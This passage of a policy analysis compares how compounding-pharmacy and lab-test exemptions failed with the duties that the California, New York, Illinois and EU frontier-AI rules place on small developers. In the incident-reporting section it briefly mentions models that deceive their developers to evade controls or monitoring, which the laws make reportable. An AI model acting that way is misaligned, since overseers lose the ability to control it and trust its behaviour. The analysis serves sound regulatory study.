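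Officials had plenty of warning. The FDA first inspected the company in 2002, after patients fell ill following its steroid injections. Partway through, the owner stopped cooperating and disputed the agency's authority. A second inspection began that autumn and concerned methylprednisolone acetate, the steroid that caused the later outbreak. In early 2003 FDA officials advised Massachusetts to stop the company from manufacturing until it could make its products reliably, but the state let it continue and settled in 2006 with an agreement requiring improvements. That December an FDA warning letter mentioned a report that the company had told doctors' offices they could put a staff member's name on a prescription. The FDA did not inspect the company again until the outbreak.

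Legal uncertainty was part of the problem. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the 1997 law's restrictions on advertising compounded drugs. Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest of that section was still valid, so for a decade the FDA could not be sure which compounding rules applied in which states.

In September 2012 a doctor in Tennessee reported an unusual case of fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Investigators traced it to injections of the company's steroid, which clinics gave mostly for back and joint pain. The steroid contained no preservative, and more than 13,000 people had received injections from three contaminated lots. By October 2013 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2013) had counted 751 infections and 64 deaths. It later added two cases, including a patient who developed meningitis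 26 months after the injection. The patients lived in 20 states, according to the North Carolina Division of Public Health's *North Carolina's Final Report on the Multi-state Outbreak of Fungal Infections*.

The exemption only nominally passed the first test of a path to oversight. Massachusetts had licensed the company and the FDA had known of it since 2002, but no official reliably knew how much it made or where it sent its products. The exemption failed the second test because compounding pharmacies had no federal duty to report when patients fell ill, and the country learned of the contamination from an alert doctor. It largely failed the third because federal law limited the FDA's access to pharmacy records, and the company contested even the access the agency had.

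The law did better on the fourth test than it first appeared to, because a pharmacy that shipped in bulk without prescriptions lost the exemption and should have faced the rules for manufacturers. But the company did not have to tell anyone when it started shipping in bulk, and no official had the job of checking. The earliest visible sign of trouble was therefore the shipments themselves. Years before anyone died, invoices would have shown hospitals ordering hundreds of identical vials for their stockrooms rather than drugs for individual patients.

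Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which created a middle category called the outsourcing facility. A compounder can voluntarily register with the FDA as one. It must then meet factory quality standards, report its products twice a year and any serious side effects, and accept inspections. In return, it may sell to hospitals without individual prescriptions and doesn't need approval for each drug.

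Registration is voluntary, but an honest compounder that wants to serve hospitals has good reason to register. An unregistered compounder keeps its exemption only if it continues to work from prescriptions for identified patients. If it ships in bulk anyway, it must meet all the requirements that apply to a manufacturer. But a company willing to invent patients could also decline to register, and officials would again have to find it themselves. An AI law that invited small frontier developers to register voluntarily would have the same weakness without the same incentive, unless it rewarded those that registered or put those that didn't at a disadvantage.

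### Laboratory tests that the FDA left alone

The FDA exempted laboratory-developed tests for longer, and much less formally. A laboratory designs and runs these tests itself on patients' samples, whereas a manufacturer sells test kits to other laboratories. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA power to review medical devices before they went on sale. The FDA considered laboratories' own tests to be devices but chose not to enforce most of the rules against them, according to Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The agency called this enforcement discretion. The exemption was not in any statute and had no set end date.

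The choice made sense at the time because hospital laboratories typically ran such tests by hand, in small numbers, for their hospitals' own patients. Later, laboratories began to sequence genes, interpret the results with complex software, and market tests nationwide from central facilities. The FDA said it had meant to spare only tests that a single laboratory designed, made and used, but laboratories were also using the same label to sell tests that didn't fit this description.

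The laboratories were still partly regulated. Under a 1988 law, the federal agency that runs Medicare certifies them, inspects them and checks their staff's qualifications. These checks cover whether a laboratory performs a test competently, but not whether the test is clinically valid, meaning that its result indicates the disease. A laboratory could therefore run a useless test very well without breaking any federal rule.

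The FDA tried several times to end the exemption it had granted. In 1992 it suggested in a draft that it had authority over the tests, but it dropped the draft after laboratories objected. It reopened the question in 2010, and in 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. In 2016 a House committee told the agency to suspend the plan and work with Congress on legislation. Congress considered one bill that would have created a new approval route for these tests and another that would have kept them under the 1988 system alone, but it passed neither.

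In May 2024 the FDA finally issued a rule that added ten words to the regulation defining diagnostic products as devices, so that the definition expressly included products a laboratory makes. Reporting, registration and labelling duties would have started in the first two years, and review before sale in the third and fourth. The agency promised to keep sparing several groups of tests, including most existing ones and those that met an unmet need within a hospital system.

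By then, the FDA estimated that the rule would initially affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, an average of about 67 each, and roughly 10,000 new tests every year. It put the total cost over two decades at between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion. Compliance costs had been too small to matter in 1976, when the tests were simple and few laboratories ran them, but they had become one of the best arguments against ending the exemption.

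Laboratories and their associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck down the rule nationwide. He held that a device under the 1976 law is a physical object, while a laboratory test is a professional service. A radiologist doesn't become a manufacturer by reading images from an X-ray machine that the FDA regulates. If the tests had always been devices, tens of thousands of professionals had broken the device law for decades, and only the FDA's choice not to enforce it had protected them from possible criminal charges. Jordan found that implausible.

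The government didn't appeal. FDA restored the old wording on 19 September 2025, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests*. No federal rule now requires proof of clinical validity for most of these tests, and probably only Congress can add one.

Delay probably hurt the FDA, though it might have lost the case even if it had issued the rule earlier, since the judge relied mainly on the statute's text. Until June 2024, American courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, a few weeks after the FDA published its rule. Papagiannopoulos thinks the result might have been different under the older approach. An authority that expects to need a power later can't assume that courts will interpret it as generously then as they do now.

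Of the four tests, this exemption did worst on whether the FDA could impose fuller duties without a new law. That was the test the agency had been surest of, and it discovered 48 years after the device law that it lacked the power. The government knew the laboratories existed because another agency certified them, but it had no register of their tests. The FDA received no regular reports of harm from most of these tests and didn't review the evidence behind them. When laboratories began advertising tests to doctors in other states, it was a visible early sign that the exemption no longer covered only hospitals testing their own patients.

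### When a full exemption is sound

In both cases, officials exempted a small, simple activity, and the activity changed while the exemption stayed the same. The compounding exemption at least depended on a fact that showed the change, namely whether a prescription named a real patient. Someone drafting an AI exemption should look for an equivalent fact. For frontier models, the obvious candidate, despite its faults, is training compute, which a developer knows in advance and outsiders can check.

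The FDA's exemption for laboratories existed only in the agency's practice, so when the agency tried to end it, the laboratories could argue that the law had never covered them. To avoid this, a drafter should first write the duty so that it plainly covers every developer, then write the exemption as an exception to it. The act should also specify who can narrow or withdraw the exception, because a regulator can't safely rely on courts to infer this.

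A version of the clause that takes account of both cases might read:

> A developer has no duties under this Act if it has never trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^24 operations, including any later training. The exemption ends on the day the developer begins a training run that it expects to exceed that number. The developer must notify the Office within 30 days of that date.

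At the rental prices used earlier, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, so the exemption would cover university projects, most start-ups, and the great majority of businesses that only use or adjust someone else's model. The 25 people would fall outside it before their large run began. They would then owe a notice, and the rest of the act could set any further duties. The Office should also be able to ask anyone who claims the exemption for their compute records. This makes the exemption slightly less than full, but the compounding case suggests that officials need the power.

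The clause will become less effective as the compute needed to train a given model falls. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the threefold annual fall used earlier, or in about two and a half years at the sixfold one. After that, a developer could match today's frontier models without telling anyone. The clause would also fail to cover some distilled models from the start. A drafter could deny the exemption to anyone who trains a model on a frontier model's answers, but students and small firms do this constantly, and the Office would be overwhelmed by notices about harmless projects.

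A full exemption is sound when the excluded developers can't come near the frontier without crossing a line that someone can observe, and when crossing it ends the exemption automatically. It is also easier to defend if another law already deals with the harm, as the 1988 law partly did for laboratories. Small users of AI often meet these conditions. For example, a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers can't become a frontier developer unnoticed. It may still cause harm in other ways, such as by using AI to hire staff, but that is a matter for a law on how AI is used.

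The federal discussion draft of June 2026, which would set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, doesn't meet them. A company with no sales would fall below any threshold Congress chose. The 25 people could finish two frontier models without giving the federal government even an address. If one of the models contributed to a death, the act would not require them to report it. The act would give officials no power to ask what the company had trained, and fuller duties would begin only when its revenue crossed the threshold.

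The draft defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a very large model, which is the fact an authority needs to know. The revenue test then exempts the company from reporting it. Congress could fix this by applying the revenue test only to the expensive duties, such as frameworks and audits, and requiring registration and incident reports from every frontier developer. The 25-person company would file a page of paperwork now and a report if something went wrong, which is little work for a company that has just spent $70 million on chips.

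## Tiering duties by developer: California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the federal draft, California, New York and Illinois already apply the revenue test only to the expensive duties. Every frontier developer has a few basic duties, and a large frontier developer has several more. The middle tier, which includes the 25-person company, consists of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations but had no more than $500 million in revenue last year.

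A developer that has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model has no duties under any of the three laws, whatever its revenue and however capable its models. California and Illinois encourage reports of serious incidents involving smaller models, but only from companies that are already frontier developers. A company with $2 billion in sales and a very efficient model trained just under the threshold therefore has fewer duties than a 25-person developer that has crossed it.

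The three statutes share most of their wording, so one table can cover them all.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, comply with it, review it yearly, and publish and justify major changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report, when releasing a model | Seven basic items | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
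| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Send to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | California: within 15 days. New York and Illinois: within 72 hours. All three: within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about compliance with the framework |
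| Whistleblower rules | California and Illinois: no retaliation or gagging contracts, and notice of rights. New York: none | California and Illinois: an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |
| Registration and fees | None | New York: a disclosure statement every two years. Illinois: one every year. Both: a share of the office's running costs |
| Independent audit | None | Illinois only: once a year |
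| Civil penalties | None | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, also fully exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Illinois has no such exemption. A wealthy private university there that trained a frontier model would probably be a large frontier developer, because the Illinois act counts all of an organisation's revenue, not only its AI revenue.

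### The middle tier, duty by duty

Suppose the 25-person developer has staff in all three states, starts training in February 2027 and releases the model in June. It becomes a frontier developer in February but doesn't have to tell anyone. A large developer would have to give New York and Illinois its names and addresses, a list of its main owners, and the names of three people officials can contact.

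The whistleblower rules also apply from February. California and Illinois forbid the company to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or to use contracts to keep them from reporting. The company must inform those employees of their rights through a workplace notice or a yearly letter. In California, if an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also order the company to pay her legal fees.

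The main weakness of the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A company with 25 people and no framework may have given nobody that job. Other employees have to rely on each state's general whistleblower law. Illinois closed most of this gap by amending its general law to bar any employer from retaliating against someone who reports a violation of the new act in good faith. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

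In June the company publishes its transparency report, which gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. All three states require the same seven items, so one web page satisfies all of them. Schruers's complaint that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses therefore hardly applies to this duty.

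The report doesn't have to include the training compute or the results of any safety test, the information an official would most want, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the model is a frontier model. The company also doesn't have to report when it shares the model with another firm mainly to develop or evaluate it, because the statutes don't count that as deployment.

Developers in the middle tier also do not have to send the state summaries of risk from internal use. If the 25 people kept their model in-house and used it to help design the next one, officials would learn of it only from an incident report, an employee or the press.

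Incident reporting is the one duty that the middle tier owes in full. A company active in all three states will in practice work to the 72-hour deadline, which starts once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If a thief copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company doesn't have to report the theft. Legislators introduced this exclusion when they limited some kinds of incident in SB 53 to those that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

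A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports could give officials early warning. But a company will notice such behaviour only if it monitors its models, and it can judge whether the risk has risen only if it has assessed the risk before. The law doesn't require middle-tier companies to do either, so they may not know when they have something to report.

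### No state can fine the middle tier under its act

The civil penalties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, even though they cover failure to report an incident, which is a duty of every frontier developer. The penalty sentence in the California Legislature's text begins with "A large frontier developer that fails", and the clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. A frontier developer with $4 million in revenue that conceals a death its model caused would break all three laws but owe no penalty under any of them.

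New York and Illinois also let their offices fine "any person" $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. Neither act defines a large frontier model. Since only large developers have to file the statement, the fine probably applies only to them, but a drafter copying these laws should correct the phrase.

State attorneys general may have other ways to act against a small frontier developer. California's Unfair Competition Law lets its attorney general sue over unlawful business practices, and New York's attorney general can seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. A victim could also cite the missing report in a lawsuit. But these routes are slow and uncertain, and they are much less likely to influence a worried founder in the 72 hours before the report is due.

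The stronger of two plausible reasons for sparing the middle tier is the size of the fine. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, but a quarter of the 25-person company's. A court could allow for this, since all three statutes tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but investors might still worry about the maximum. The other reason is that California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", though that phrase hardly describes a company that has just trained a model above 10^26 operations.

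A lower maximum penalty would address that concern better than no penalty. The cost of the training run is a better basis for the maximum than revenue, because a laboratory with no sales would pay nothing under a revenue-based penalty. A maximum of 1 per cent of that cost would be $700,000 for the 25-person team's $70 million run, and a court could impose far less for a late report.

Without a penalty, the basic duties work mainly on companies that would have behaved responsibly anyway. They still help an honest founder know where and when to report, and they give an employee a clear violation to cite. But incident reporting matters most when a company has a reason to stay silent, and these laws do little to counter that reason.

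### How many companies this affects

There is no official count of the middle tier, and the three laws won't produce one. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements, and California has no register. To estimate the tier's size, outsiders have to combine estimates of training compute, which many developers don't disclose, with estimates of revenue, which private companies don't have to publish.

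The law firm Crowell & Moring counts a handful of models above 10^26 operations, so roughly a handful of developers, at most, have trained one. Some of them, such as OpenAI and Google, have revenue far above $500 million. The middle tier therefore probably contains very few companies with public models, and it may contain none. It could also contain companies that no outsider has counted, because a developer enters the tier when it begins a training run, months before anyone can examine the resulting model.

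The tier may not stay small. If there are more than 200 models by 2030, as projected, and a tenth come from companies under the revenue line, the tier will cover about 20. A legislature will find it easier to add a penalty now, while few companies would have to pay it.

The thresholds probably distort behaviour less than a full exemption would. A company has little reason to stay below 10^26 operations to avoid publishing a seven-item web page and taking on a duty that carries no fine. The $500 million revenue threshold matters more, because a company that exceeded it in the previous year becomes subject to the framework, fees and penalties. But a company with $490 million in sales would rarely turn away customers to avoid compliance costs of perhaps a few million dollars.

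### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor with experience in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. As in financial auditing, though, the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

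The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that contains the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the honesty rule. The auditor does not certify that any model is safe, so a company with a vague framework might pass by following it. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, outside the audit's formal scope, but the auditor would still see some of the company's incident handling because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

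The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid it to take notes or make copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for access, the company can still make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

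None of this applies to the 25-person developer, and extending the yearly audit to it would be hard to justify. The audit's cost is largely fixed, so it would burden a small developer far more than a large one. An auditor would also have little to check, because the audit mostly tests whether a company has followed its framework, and the middle tier doesn't have to write one. A better extension would let the agency order a single review of a smaller developer after a serious incident. Most companies in the tier would never have to pay for a review, and officials could still examine a company when they had reason to.

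### California's first year

California's law is the only one of the three with a record, and little of that record is public so far. The state's first annual reports aren't due until 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on whistleblower reports, both using only anonymous, combined figures. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

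Until then, outsiders can mostly check only what companies publish. They can easily find a large developer's framework, but its existence is little evidence of the law's effect, because the legislature noted in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the act doesn't require the attorney general to announce investigations, so a year without publicised penalties would be weak evidence that every company complied.

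The January figures will be hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the report shows no incidents in the middle tier, it might be that none happened, that the tier is empty, or that companies facing no fine didn't report them. The office could separate the figures by tier, but with so few companies, this might reveal who had reported. A register would help here too, since officials would at least know how many companies could have reported and didn't.

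### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states and nationwide. Congress could end that by pre-empting (overriding) the state laws, but no federal statute does so as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

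The main attempts since then have come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

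Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override these laws. He advocates state regulation, but he seems right about the president's order, because telling government lawyers to sue a state doesn't change what the state's law requires. The FTC's theory is harder to judge until a court rules on it.

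Federal pressure can still change state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law based on notices in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act but before any court had decided the cases. A Utah bill with the same two thresholds as the three frontier laws, 10^26 operations and $500 million, cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the chamber's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session, according to Keith.

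Congress has moved towards leaving stronger state laws alone. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a summary of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand.

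The full text of the rewrite is not yet public, and the bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, Lau and colleagues report. That makes a floor more likely than a ban, but not certain.

A federal floor would be awkward to apply to tiered state laws. If the federal act fined small frontier developers that hid incidents but required no audits, Illinois's law would be more protective than the federal act for large developers and less protective for the middle tier. A federal drafter should therefore require the comparison duty by duty and tier by tier. Otherwise, a state's strong rule for large companies might preserve its weak rule for small ones.

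The state laws also let a state office accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then choose to follow the federal rules instead. In California and Illinois, the federal rules can qualify without requiring any report to the state, so a developer could comply without telling state officials about an incident. New York requires developers that choose the federal rules to send its office copies of their federal reports at the same time.

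### Scoring the design

| Test of the path to oversight | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority knows the developer exists | No. The company publishes a web page at release and notifies nobody | No. Only large developers register | No. Only large developers register |
| It hears of incidents | Partly: within 15 days, with no civil penalty for silence | Partly: within 72 hours, with no civil penalty for silence | Partly: within 72 hours, with no civil penalty for silence |
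| It can demand information | No express power over the middle tier | Perhaps, by making a rule | No express power over the middle tier |
| It can impose fuller duties without a new law | Only when revenue passes $500 million | Partly: the office can consider new reporting rules | Only when revenue passes $500 million |

The design informs the state best about incidents and worst about which developers exist. That order should be reversed, because an office can't notice missing reports from a company it doesn't know exists. On the last test, a company's duties grow automatically when its revenue passes $500 million, but not when its models become more dangerous.

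New York does better because its office's power to make rules isn't limited to large developers. The office could plausibly require the middle tier to register or to report what happened after an incident. But the act's penalty clause would still cover only large developers, so the office could create a duty for the 25-person developer but couldn't fine it for ignoring that duty.

An amendment could fix most of this in two sentences:

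> Within 30 days of beginning to train its first frontier model, a frontier developer shall give the Office its name, address, a contact person and its estimate of the model's training compute. If a frontier developer that is not a large frontier developer fails to give this notice, or to report a critical safety incident, it is liable to a civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of the cost of training the model concerned.

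The clause would leave the framework and the audit with the large developers and would require perhaps an hour's work from the 25 people. It would not help with a company that stays below 10^26 operations, however capable its models become.

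## Tiering duties by model: the EU rules for general-purpose AI

The EU sets tiers by model, whereas the American states set them by developer. Chapter V of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Nothing in the chapter depends on the developer's annual revenue, so in Europe the 25-person company would have the same legal duties as the largest developers in the world. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated copy of the act, shows that the July 2026 changes kept this structure.

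### What each tier requires

The lower tier includes models far below the frontier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model can count as general-purpose once its training takes more than 10^23 operations, which would cost about $70,000 at the rental price used earlier. The Commission first proposed a threshold one-tenth as high, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model with one narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count even above the threshold.

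Article 53 gives four duties to every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must write technical documentation of the model's design, training data, training compute and energy use, and hand it over if asked by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits.

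Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 adds four duties for their providers, and the open-source relief no longer applies. Providers must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers that store it from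 attack. Of these four duties, middle-tier developers in the three American states have only incident reporting.

A company can become a provider by modifying someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. That much compute would cost about $2.3 million, which many start-ups could afford.

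### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this is hard to establish, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and that much computing would cost about $7 million.

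Suppose the 25-person company starts its run of 10^26 operations on 1 February 2027 and plans to sell the model in Europe in June. Its ten thousand chips pass 10^25 operations about 12 days later. Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. On the reading most generous to the company, the notice is due on 26 February. A stricter official could argue that the company knew it would meet the condition when it rented the chips, so the two weeks began before training. Either way, the Commission would learn of the company more than three months before release, while California, New York and Illinois would receive no notice of it.

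The company can contest the presumption by arguing in its notice that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. These arguments have to be about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so having few staff or low sales wouldn't help. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects what the model can do or is likely to be able to do, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model at ten times the threshold therefore has a weak case. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having had systemic risk from the day it met the condition, so a company that delayed its safety work while waiting for an answer would already be late.

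The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it learns that the model should have been notified and wasn't, or if the model is below 10^25 operations but has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must give reasons and the provider's contact details.

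Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the training compute, or an estimate based on cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in tests of capability, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
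- the number of registered end-users

The list doesn't include headcount, revenue or funding. Its last two items favour little-known companies, since a laboratory with an excellent model and no customers would score nothing on either. But the Commission weighs the criteria together, and strong test results could be enough for designation. A provider can ask for a reassessment from six months after the decision if it has new reasons.

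None of these steps exempts small firms, but the act does exempt models built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a frontier model and used it only to design the next one would probably have no duties under the act, because it would never become a provider. This gap benefits small and large developers alike. The American laws avoid it for large developers by requiring them to report risks from internal use.

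### What a firm's size does change

Chapter V mentions the size of the provider only in Article 56, which requires the performance indicators and reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in size and capacity. Independent experts wrote the current code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, and one that doesn't has to show by other means that its own approach is adequate. The second route probably suits small firms badly, since they would have to design their own approach and defend it to officials.

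The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies only to the upper tier. In a recital, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write that simplified ways of complying "should be possible as proportionate" for SMEs and small mid-caps, for example by exempting them from some reporting commitments.

This recital offers less relief than it seems to. A recital explains the rules that follow it and doesn't usually create a right, and this one doesn't list the commitments that a small firm may skip. It relies on Article 56, where "reporting" means regular progress reports on how a signatory is implementing the code. Article 55 separately requires incident reports, and a voluntary code can't waive a duty in the act. A small provider could probably send fewer progress reports, but it would still have to report incidents such as a death.

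The main commitments apply in full. A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. For the 25-person company, that means 26 March at the latest. It would then have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level requires, and estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached.

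The code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, including versions with few safeguards. SMEs and small mid-caps can ask the AI Office for help with this monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider may not need outside evaluators for this monitoring if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already available, and it also doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and safety report for such a model. Large companies can use this route too. It probably helps a small firm whose models trail the leaders', because a comparable model will already be on the market. Appropriately, it doesn't help a small firm that gets ahead of them.

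Staffing may be harder than paperwork. Under Commitment 8 of the code, a provider must allocate four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff and computing power. In a company of 25, the person who owns a risk could easily end up checking her own work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment partly through the EU's general principle of proportionality. It also sets out priorities and a checklist, which a small provider could reasonably use to decide what to do first.

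### Fines

Article 99 of the act, which covers AI systems such as recruitment software, sets lower maximum fines for small firms. Most of its maximum fines are the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, but for an SME the maximum is the lower of the two. The July 2026 amendments extended the SME rule to small mid-caps for most infringements.

Providers of general-purpose models fall under Article 101, which has no such rule. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. If the 25-person company has €4 million in sales, it could be fined up to nearly four times that amount. Under the Article 99 rule, its maximum fine would be €120,000.

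The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. It must consider proportionality, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine, so a maximum fine for a late form is hard to imagine. But investors will see the €15 million maximum, and the article doesn't specify how much less a small firm should expect to pay. The EU still has the better rule for deterrence, because a cap of €120,000 would be trivial to a company that had just spent $70 million on chips, and the American acts set no fine for such a company. A maximum tied to the cost of the training run would be fairer than either.

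### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

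The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training summary or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from over 30 companies, some of them Chinese, though it describes the requests as being about safety.

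The Commission hasn't named any of the more than 30 companies that received letters for publishing too little, but some of them are probably small. If so, the lower tier has already been useful, because a missing summary gave the Office a reason to write to a company it might otherwise have ignored.

The Office also accepts reports of problems from outsiders. Engineers and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. In the same article, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. For a small laboratory with one product, an order to withdraw its model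 could be worse than a fine.

The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to strengthen its technical capacity, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, it has also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk.

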